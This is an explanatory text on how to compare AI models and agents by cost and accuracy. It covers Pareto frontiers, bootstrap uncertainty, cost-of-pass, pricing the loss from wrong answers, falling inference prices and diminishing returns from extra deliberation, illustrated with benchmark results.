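The hull is based on the assumption that a buyer can assign cases to systems at random. Kapoor and colleagues make this assumption in their agent leaderboard, HAL, where they plot hulls because a user can run one agent 30% of the time and another 70%. They also add a point with zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose not to deploy an agent.

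The premise is reasonable for bulk work. A shop that wants to sort 100,000 product descriptions into categories cares about the total bill and the total number of errors, not which system handled which description. For $2,160, F would sort 82,000 correctly, and the mixture of B and C would sort about 83,480 correctly.

When the cases are patients, the premise is open to dispute. Among 1,000 patients, the mixture would give about 165 wrong answers and F would give 180. Before the draw, every patient has a better chance of a correct answer under the mixture, which is a serious argument in its favour. But the draw assigns 420 patients to B, and about 84 of them receive a wrong answer, compared with 59 if they had all been given C. Doctors accept random assignment in a clinical trial because nobody yet knows which treatment is better, whereas the hospital already knows that B is less accurate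 than C. A patient who asks the same question twice might also get answers from two different systems, which makes errors harder to explain and trace.

Extended dominance in health economics faces the same objection, because it assumes that a health service may give different treatments to patients with identical needs. If a hospital rejects the lottery and can spend at most $0.025 per case, F is its best choice, and a chart showing only the hull would omit it. Here, though, giving C to the 420 patients who would otherwise get B costs only $8.40 in total. The dispute matters in practice only when the better system is too expensive to give to everyone.

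### How certain a frontier is

E answers two more of the 200 cases correctly than C. Suppose that E corrects 10 of C's 28 errors but gets 8 cases wrong that C got right. Only these 18 cases give evidence about which configuration is more accurate. The standard error of the difference is √(10 + 8 − 2²/200) ≈ 4.24 answers, or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for E's one-point gain runs from about −3.2 to +5.2 points.

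The $12 figure is therefore very uncertain. At the top of the interval, E gains about ten correct answers for its extra $24, or $2.30 each. As the gain shrinks towards zero, the price per answer rises without limit, and if the true gain is zero or negative, C dominates E. The evaluator would need about 3,450 cases to narrow the interval to one percentage point either side, assuming C and E disagree as often as before. Running both on them would cost about $620.

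A paired bootstrap can extend this analysis to the whole frontier. The evaluator draws 200 cases at random, with replacement, from the original 200, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn case keeps its results and costs for all six configurations. The evaluator computes the frontier for the new sample, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and counts how often each configuration is on the frontier. In the example, E would beat C in about 64% of the samples and be dominated in the rest. The evaluator could print that percentage beside E's point on the chart.

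The bootstrap should keep each case's results together, because a case that is hard for one configuration is often hard for the others. Treating C and E as if they had answered different cases would widen the interval from 4.2 points either side to 6.7. The bootstrap also accounts for uncertainty in costs, which can be large when a few runs cost far more than the rest. The same method applies to the hull, where F would need only three more correct answers to reach the line from B to C.

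*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) uses a paired bootstrap to compare Gemini 3.8 Flash with Claude Opus 5 on 555 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes business records, for instance by taking a payment or moving an appointment. Flash completed 464 tasks, including 50 that Opus failed, and Opus completed 459, including 45 that Flash failed. The interval for Flash's lead of 0.9 percentage points runs from −2.5 to +4.3 points. Flash's run cost $16.12 and Opus's cost $191.00, so Flash dominates Opus on the observed figures, but the interval allows for Opus being more accurate.

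The large difference in cost still makes the choice between them fairly clear, even though the data don't show which is more accurate. At the end of the interval most favourable to Opus, it would complete 14 more tasks than Flash for an extra $175, or about $12.50 per additional task. Flash's average cost per task is three cents.

This kind of bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, but the same system can also succeed at a task one day and fail it the next. Banerjee and colleagues therefore ran all sixteen of their systems three times. Flash completed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but its result changed on 30 tasks. It came first in all three rounds, which is stronger evidence of its lead over Opus than the first round alone. Lower in the ranking, systems with similar scores changed places.

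Selection also tends to make the top end of a frontier look better than it is. When an evaluator compares many similar configurations, the one with the highest score has probably had some luck. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, for example, eight systems scored within 2.9 points of one another. Retesting the configurations on the frontier with new cases would correct for this.

### How few systems reach the frontier

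HAL is the broadest published set of cost-accuracy frontiers for agents. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Prices per million tokens ranged from $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output with Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 and $75 with Claude Opus 4.1.

The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a given benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest, was on seven of the nine frontiers, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on four each, and DeepSeek R1 was on none. Higher reasoning effort often did not raise accuracy, which put many of the costlier runs below the frontier. Small gains in accuracy could also be expensive. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% for about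 a fifth of the cost.

Because HAL plots hulls, these counts omit any configuration that, like F in the invented example, is off the hull even though no other system dominates it. The researchers also did not run Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, where they expected it to cost about $20,000, so nobody knows whether it would have reached that frontier. They ran most configurations only once, so the relative positions of closely matched systems are uncertain too.

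The pattern recurs with newer models. Thirteen of the sixteen systems in *CRM-Agent-Bench* have a price, and only three of them are on the frontier. This table shows those three and two of the ten that others dominate:

| System | Cost of 555 tasks | Tasks completed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | $2.14 | 357 | On the frontier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.77 | 448 | On the frontier, $0.03 per additional task |
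| GPT-5.4 Nano | $5.86 | 439 | Dominated by Luna |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $16.12 | 464 | On the frontier, $0.71 per additional task |
| Claude Opus 5 | $191.00 | 459 | Dominated by Flash |

Flash dominates all eight systems that cost more. The costs cover the agent but not the simulated customer or the judge. Banerjee and colleagues also charge all input at the full rate, even when it came from a cache. This treats every model alike, but it doesn't reproduce a customer's bill, and it could push a system that relies on caching off the frontier, as it would with F. The three systems without a price run on the researchers' own hardware. One of them, Inkling Small, completed 442 tasks and might reach the frontier for a buyer who already owns suitable machines.

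The frontier also depends on the mix of tasks. On the 125 customer-support tasks, Opus 5 completed three more than Flash, so Flash would not dominate Opus 5 for a company that needs an agent only for support. But a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks combinations of agent and model by their average success and cost per task over six benchmarks. These were its top five:

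| Agent | Model | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

Among these five, the Gemini system dominates the one in the last row, at least when success rates are rounded to whole percentages. A mixture of the Gemini system and OpenAI Solo beats both Claude Code and Smolagent, so only two of the five are on the hull. Moving from the cheaper of those two to the other costs $7.88 more per task and raises success by 11 percentage points, or about $72 for each additional completed task. That may be a good price for a company whose employees would otherwise spend hours on a failed task.

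### The agent around the model

Changing a system's scaffold, the part that surrounds the model, can move the system as far on the cost-accuracy chart as changing the model. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues ran GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold for $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold for $1,577. The GPT-5 system was about two points more accurate at about a ninth of the cost.

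The researchers present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the two systems also use different models. Their results suggest that the two factors interact, since Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* allows a cleaner comparison because four of its top five systems use the same model. With Opus 4.5, success ranges from 62% to 73% and cost per task from $3.78 to $8.54, depending only on the agent. Failed runs in these experiments cost 20 to 54% more than successful ones, so an agent that gives up early on a task it would fail anyway can be cheaper without being less accurate.

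HAL also compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffolds were more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. But the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so often neither was better on both accuracy and cost.

The largest recent effect comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle benchmarks and plots scores against cost. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places agents in small games without telling them the rules or the goal, and gives higher scores for solving the games in fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second set-up, the provider adapter, also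 keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
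| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Only two of the twelve configurations are on the frontier: the adapter at max effort and the adapter at high effort. Moving from max to high adds $1,485 to the cost and 1.3 points to the score. In the standard set-up, max effort scores highest and costs least, so it dominates every lower setting. This is probably because a model that plans badly needs more turns, and each turn adds to the cost.

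People disagree about whether the two set-ups belong on one chart. The standard set-up is the same for all models, but it leaves out features that customers can use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, rejects set-ups tailored to it but accepts general settings open to every customer. He tolerates differences between providers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now reports both set-ups with separate labels. The adapter's figures are more useful to a buyer, while the standard figures are better for comparing the models themselves.

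### Frontiers that move

The same runs can produce different frontiers in tokens and in dollars. In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks on which it ran, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It used few tokens for its accuracy, but each was expensive. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Flash used the fewest tokens and completed the most tasks, so it is alone on the token frontier, while two cheaper models join it on the dollar frontier. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tied for the lowest accuracy but is on the frontier for waiting time because it was the fastest.

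Dollar frontiers also shift when providers change prices. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. A price rise need not change which systems are on the frontier. When Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in price in January 2027, its run on *CRM-Agent-Bench* would cost $32.24, still less than any of the eight systems it dominates. But moving up from Luna to Flash would then cost $1.72 per additional task instead of $0.71, which might change a buyer's choice.

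New systems can displace old ones within months. Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for CORE-Bench Hard, where it reproduced 51.1% of the papers for $412. The project's public leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, now lists Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold at 77.8% for $87. Manual scoring that fixed grading errors raises this to 95.5%, and the researchers have declared the benchmark solved. The leaderboard has grown to 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it studies reliability. Its frontiers therefore describe older systems, though they still illustrate how large a cost difference a ranking by accuracy can hide. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, two systems share first place with 9.2%, but one cost $111.11 and the other $1.74.

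*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the tasks on the older puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.81 per task. A program that made the model repeatedly revise its solutions raised this to 54% at $31 per task, or about $131 for each additional task solved. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits the computing power of each entry, solved 24% at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25% a year later. If the winner's costs were anywhere near those of the previous year, it was both much more accurate and much cheaper than the $31 system.

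When the best systems all score close to 100%, cost is the main thing left to compare. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, its cost chart shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs, including those that scored over 98%. A spending cap keeps a chart readable, but it can leave out the most expensive systems on the frontier, so readers may mistake the highest score under the cap for the highest score overall.

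ARC Prize also estimates what people cost on its benchmark. It paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The electricity needed to power a human brain would cost only 0.067 cents per game. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 19,000, so whether a person dominates a machine could depend on which is used. The payment is the relevant figure for an employer deciding who should do the work, but energy is a fairer basis for comparing how efficiently brains and computers learn, provided that the machine's cost is also measured in energy rather than a provider's prices.

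## Cost per correct answer and the price of a wrong one

A cost-accuracy frontier usually leaves the buyer with several configurations to choose from, but many evaluators would rather rank them all by a single number. An obvious candidate is the cost per correct answer.

### Deriving cost-of-pass

Suppose that an attempt at a problem costs C and succeeds with probability R, that attempts are independent, and that the buyer keeps trying until one succeeds. The buyer always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − R, a third with probability (1 − R)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

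1 + (1 − R) + (1 − R)² + … = 1 ÷ R,

so the expected cost of one correct answer is

cost-of-pass = C ÷ R.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as an unreliable producer of correct answers. It introduced the measure cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If an attempt costs $0.01 and succeeds half the time, the cost-of-pass is $0.02. If attempts never succeed, it is infinite.

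Under this measure, a more expensive system is better only if it raises accuracy by a larger proportion than cost. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of agents on defensive software security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of the time at $0.04 per attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of the time at $1.85. The cost-of-pass is therefore about $0.07 for DeepSeek and $2.76 for Claude. The more expensive system has the lower cost-of-pass in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long jobs at a computer's command line. Grok 4.5 passed 28.3% of the tasks at roughly $11 per task attempted, or about $39 per pass, while MiniMax M3 passed 6.5% at roughly $6, or about $92 per pass.

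### A human expert as fallback

These four figures divide an average cost by an average accuracy, which can be badly misleading when some problems are harder than others. Suppose two models each cost $0.01 per attempt and score 50%. The steady model solves the same half of the problems every time and never solves the rest, while the erratic model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Dividing the averages gives $0.02 per correct answer for both. That is correct for the erratic model, but the steady model will never solve half of the problems, however often the buyer retries.

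Erol and colleagues therefore calculate cost-of-pass for each problem separately and add a human expert, whom they assume to be always right. A problem's frontier cost-of-pass is the lower of the expert's fee and the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models, and they average this over problems. With an expert who charges $10, the erratic model still costs $0.02 per correct answer, but the steady one costs ($0.01 + $10) ÷ 2, or about $5.

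The gap is just as wide in real data. GPT-4o scored 14.58% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, at about one cent per attempt. Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives roughly $0.07 per correct answer, whereas Erol and colleagues report $14.01. Their expert charges $20 per AIME problem, so almost all of the $14.01 must be fees for the 70% or so of problems that GPT-4o never solved.

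### Results for ten older models

The study covers ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. Three are lightweight (under $1 per million tokens), three are large general-purpose models, and four are reasoning models. Each model attempted up to 128 problems from each of six datasets, eight times per problem. The table gives the expert's fee and, for each class, the lowest cost per correct answer that any one model achieved with the expert as fallback.

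| Dataset | Expert | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | $0.10 | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
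| AIME 2024 | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Lightweight models were cheapest for addition, which nearly every model got right nearly every time. Reasoning models did far better on the two sets of competition problems, even though some cost many times as much per token.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. If the true chance of success is 10%, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the calculation then includes the expert's full fee. The results are sensitive to resampling. In the researchers' bootstrap for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA-Diamond, the 95% interval runs from $23.11 to $28.09 and doesn't contain the estimate of $18.58, probably because resampling can drop a rare success but can't add one to a problem that had none.

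The researchers also tracked the frontier as new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. They fitted a curve that decays exponentially toward a constant floor. The part above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. The total falls more slowly than that as it approaches the floor, which makes sense if the expert still has to solve a few problems.

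Finally, they tested three ways of changing how the lightweight and large models deliberate. Self-revision reduced the frontier cost-of-pass by 24.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ, and had no effect on the other four datasets. TALE-EP, a prompt that makes the model estimate how many tokens it needs and keep to that budget, reduced it by 66.6% on GSM8K, 50% on GPQA-Diamond, 24.5% on BBQ and 16.6% on AIME, and by almost nothing on the other two. Several of these numbers are suspiciously close to simple fractions (a quarter, two thirds, a half, a sixth), as one would expect if only a handful of problems still went to the expert and the technique let a model handle one or two of them instead. The gains are therefore weak evidence that these techniques help, even for models of that generation.

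Majority voting with three or four samples brought no gain on any dataset. A vote over k samples costs k times as much as one sample. It can be right only if at least one of the samples is right, and the chance of that is at most k times the chance for a single sample. So if every sample costs the full price, voting cannot lower the cost-of-pass of any problem with any model. Voting is for buyers who can't recognise a correct answer, since those who can are able to stop at the first correct sample.

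### Attempts that depend on each other

Retries with feedback depend on earlier attempts, unlike fresh samples from the same model on the same problem, which are close to independent. *Seq@K* (2026) compares plain repeated attempts with attempts that follow a critic's comments on the previous one. If the comments help, the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next, so 1 ÷ R overstates the number of attempts needed.

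In other settings, a failed attempt can spoil the next one. An agent that refunds the wrong customer, for example, changes the records it would start from on a retry. Buyers of such agents want the same task to succeed every time, so the steady imaginary model is now preferable to the erratic one. Over 20 trials of each task, the steady model succeeds every time on half of the tasks, while the erratic model has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding every time on any given task.

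*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs eighteen models 20 times on each task in simulated business workflows. It ranks them by cost per successful attempt and by cost per reliably solved task, which is a model's total bill divided by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but ranked only third on cost per reliably solved task. GPT-5.4 ranked first on that measure at $6.80, followed by GPT-6 Astra at $7.45, which had ranked eighth on cost per successful attempt.

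### Checking the answers

A system can stop at the first correct answer only if a person or program can recognise it. Checking may cost almost nothing for a program with a good set of tests, but it can cost much more than answering when the task is a medical question or a legal memo. *Seq@K* counts the judge's charges in the cost for one benchmark but not for another, so its two cost charts don't measure the same thing.

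*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) extends cost-of-pass to include the cost of validating each answer and the rate at which users retry after a failure, since nobody reruns a system indefinitely. The extended measure equals the original if validation is free and users always retry.

Even a small checking cost changes the ranking in the example of 200 written cases. If every check costs v, the cost-of-pass becomes (C + v) ÷ R. When checks are free, configuration A, the small model, is cheapest at $0.0029 per correct answer, compared with $0.0125 for configuration B and $0.035 for configuration C. B becomes cheaper than A once a check costs 5.4 cents, and C becomes cheaper than B at about 26 cents, the cost of 16 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. The debate, configuration E, becomes the cheapest only when a check costs more than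 about $10.

This calculation still assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses some, or if nobody checks, people will act on wrong answers.

### Adding the loss from a wrong answer

Configuration A gives a wrong answer in 30% of cases. Cost-of-pass counts each of these as a wasted $0.002 and nothing more. The repair is to give wrong answers a price. The error loss, L, is the value of the harm that a wrong answer does, and the buyer should choose the configuration with the lowest

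total cost per case = cost per case + error rate × L.

This formula applies to a buyer who uses whatever answer comes back. For four values of L, the totals are:

| Configuration | Error rate | L = $0.05 | L = $0.20 | L = $1 | L = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small model | 30% | **$0.017** | $0.062 | $0.302 | $6.00 |
| B: larger model | 20% | $0.020 | **$0.050** | $0.210 | $4.01 |
| F: self-revision | 18% | $0.031 | $0.058 | $0.202 | $3.62 |
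| C: long reasoning | 14% | $0.037 | $0.058 | **$0.170** | $2.83 |
| D: five samples with a vote | 16% | $0.058 | $0.082 | $0.210 | $3.25 |
| E: debate | 13% | $0.157 | $0.176 | $0.280 | **$2.75** |

The best choice changes where two totals are equal. C beats B when $0.030 + 0.14L is less than $0.010 + 0.20L, which means L exceeds $0.020 ÷ 0.06, or $0.33. This is the incremental cost per additional correct answer from B to C. The same calculation puts the switch from A to B at $0.08 and the switch from C to E at $12, which also match the incremental costs along the convex hull. F is never the best choice, whatever the value of L, because it lies below the hull.

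Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add two terms to the same sum: a price for each second of waiting and a price for declining to answer. They prove that varying these prices traces out the entire Pareto frontier under certain regularity conditions. A short list of separate configurations like the one above doesn't meet those conditions, which is why F drops out.

They applied the method to six models on hard questions from the MATH dataset. When waiting cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice if a wrong answer cost more than one cent. When each minute of waiting cost $10, that threshold rose to $10. These figures are for models from early 2025, but they show how much the choice of model can depend on whether somebody is waiting for the answer.

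Error losses are hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson try it for medical diagnosis, using American malpractice claims. They take $500,000 as the cost of a claim, one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of claims, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100. The expected cost of an error is then

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333.

The paper gives this result but also, a few lines earlier, a figure of about $1,000. A more serious problem is that the estimate covers only what errors cost doctors and their insurers. Most diagnostic errors never lead to a claim, so it leaves out most of the harm to patients. It also treats all errors alike, although a missed heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test.

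A rough estimate of L is often good enough, because the buyer only needs to know which side of a switching point it falls on. Both $333 and $1,000 are far above $12, so the buyer should choose E either way. But when errors are this costly, small uncertainties about accuracy are expensive. At $333 per error, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $3.33 per case, 22 times what the debate costs to run. The data on 200 cases are consistent with E being three points less accurate than C or five points more accurate. A hospital in this position should care much more about testing both configurations on more cases than about the price of tokens.

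Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful work should usually deploy the most powerful model available. This follows if that model is also the most accurate at that work, which the buyer has to check.

### The error loss behind every ranking

Any rule that picks one configuration from a frontier implies a price for errors, though some evaluators may prefer a single score because it spares them from setting one. Ranking by cost alone treats errors as free, while ranking by accuracy alone makes sense only if the loss from an error is so large that no difference in running costs could matter.

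Choosing the configuration with the lowest cost-of-pass, v, gives the same result as assuming that a wrong answer does harm worth v, the cost of buying a correct answer to replace it. Every configuration costs at least v × R per case, so with an error loss of v its total cost is at least v × R + v × (1 − R) = v, and only the configuration with the lowest cost-of-pass reaches that minimum. In the example, v is 0.29 cents. On *CWE-bench* it is about 7 cents, while the switching point between DeepSeek and Opus is $1.81 ÷ 0.095, or about $19. A security flaw that an agent fails to deal with could easily cost a company more than that.

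*Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a stricter definition of success, dividing the cost of three trials by the share of tasks that a model solves in all three. Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.31 per task by this measure and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $2.67, but Gemini reliably solves only 48.4% of the tasks, compared with 70.8% for Opus. The calculation still assumes that the tasks Gemini gets wrong do no harm.

The expert fallback prices a failure at the expert's fee. When Erol and colleagues recalculated their results with Indian wages, keeping the same models and answers, the ranking of two models reversed. At the American fee of $20 per AIME problem, OpenAI's o1 beat the cheaper DeepSeek-R1, with $2.85 per correct answer against $3.41. At the Indian fee of $4.55, DeepSeek-R1 won with $0.84 against $1.29.

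Errors cost some buyers more than others, so an evaluator who publishes a ranking should either state the cost per error they assumed or list the error costs at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own.

### The falling price of a given score

Switching points depend on prices, and prices for a given level of accuracy have fallen very fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. It then estimated how quickly the cost of running a benchmark at a constant score fell, using only models that no earlier model dominated.

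| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The researchers summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below 1, so those data can't rule out a rise in cost. When the researchers included models that others dominated, the falls shrank to 3.8-fold for GPQA-Diamond and 1.6-fold for SWE-bench. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attribute roughly a threefold fall per year to better algorithms.

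Roodman and Bye (2026) give a newer, higher estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004.

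Costs fall faster for newly reached levels of performance. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a 31-fold annual fall for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. An average rate therefore depends on which scores the researchers tracked.

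Estimates of how fast prices are falling also depend on whether they count the tokens used. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count all the tokens used, and newer models use more. But token use can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

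The main dissent is Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, Zhu estimates that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year, but that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The studies probably disagree partly because they track different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so their figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the best offer, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The index is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by two thirds.

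### Rising bills for benchmarks

Although reaching a fixed score has become cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast, so much of the apparent progress came with higher spending.

The same trend affects anyone who runs benchmarks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that in early 2025 Artificial Analysis paid $109 to test GPT-4o on seven benchmarks and $2,767 to test o1, which generated eight times as many tokens at a higher price. Testing 12 reasoning models cost about $5,200, more than twice as much as testing over 80 models without reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period they studied, and that testing some models on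 SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Agent benchmarks can be even more expensive. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, each task takes an average of 89 minutes and costs an average of $10.80.

High bills force evaluators to economise on runs and models, as happened with HAL, and make it harder for universities to check companies' results.

### How long a frontier lasts

A published frontier goes out of date as fast as others can offer the same accuracy for less. In the example, C costs three times as much as B, so once C's accuracy is available at a third of its present price, a new configuration will dominate B. This takes about eight months if costs fall 5-fold per year and about five months if they fall 13-fold. After a year of 10-fold decline, 86% accuracy would cost $0.003 per case, and B, F, C and D would all be off the frontier. The cheap end may last longer, because prices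 fall much more slowly for low scores.

The loss from a wrong answer doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper. If every configuration became ten times cheaper over the next year, the switching points would drop to 0.8 cents, 3.3 cents and $1.20. A buyer who loses $2 on each wrong answer should choose C at today's prices and E at the lower ones, even though neither would have become more accurate.

Readers can recalculate the cost of the runs behind an old frontier at current prices, but the frontier itself goes out of date as better systems come on sale. A buyer should look for newer systems before relying on a frontier more than about six months old, especially near the top, where prices fall fastest.

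## Why extra deliberation brings less and less

In the example of 200 written cases, the price of one more correct answer rises at every step. This happens along any convex hull, so the example doesn't explain why deliberation should become less productive. The reasons depend on what a system does with the extra computation, which sometimes makes the answers worse.

One step of deliberation might be another sample, another round of debate or another thousand reasoning tokens. It affects accuracy only if it changes the final answer. Suppose that a step fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. If a wrong answer causes a loss L, then

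marginal value of the step = (f − s) × L − cost of the step.

Moving from long reasoning (C) to debate (E) fixed 10 of the 200 answers and spoiled 8, so f is 5% and s is 4%. With these values, the formula gives a switching point of $12, the same as before.

Returns diminish when f − s stays positive but shrinks with each step. On a plateau, f − s is zero, so another step isn't worth taking, however serious an error would be. In a reversal, s exceeds f, so another step does harm even if it is free. When returns are diminishing, a hospital should deliberate longer than a shop because its errors do more damage, but both should stop once they reach a plateau.

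### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that attempts are independent, and that a checker accepts every correct answer and nothing else. The system fails only if all k attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.3, accuracy is 30% with one attempt, 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Each further attempt adds 70% as much as the one before. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second 21 and the eighth only 2.5. Accuracy can't fall with more attempts, because the checker never replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

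The gains shrink only because fewer problems remain unsolved. Each attempt at an unsolved problem still has a 30% chance of success. If an attempt costs one cent and the system draws one sample at a time, stopping at the first success, every additional correct answer costs about 3.3 cents. If the system instead draws all eight samples in parallel, it runs the eighth on every problem, even though the first seven solve 92% of them. Each correct answer added by the eighth sample then costs about 40 cents.

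### Problems of unequal difficulty

Real test sets mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model has a 59% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test set and a 1% chance in the other half. It solves 30% of the problems on the first attempt, on average. Eight attempts solve 54%, compared with 94% if every problem had a 30% chance, and reaching 94% takes more than 200 attempts. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls. Even a system that stops at the first success therefore needs more and more attempts for each additional problem it solves.

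The same thing happens when difficulty varies smoothly. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1 ÷ (k + 1), or 11% after eight attempts. If every problem had a 50% success rate, only 0.4% would remain unsolved after eight.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, for large k, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as a power law, k^(−b), if and only if the density of per-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. If success rates are spread evenly near zero, b = 1 and halving the failures takes about twice as many attempts. The exponent b is smaller when more problems are nearly impossible, and at b = 0.3 halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

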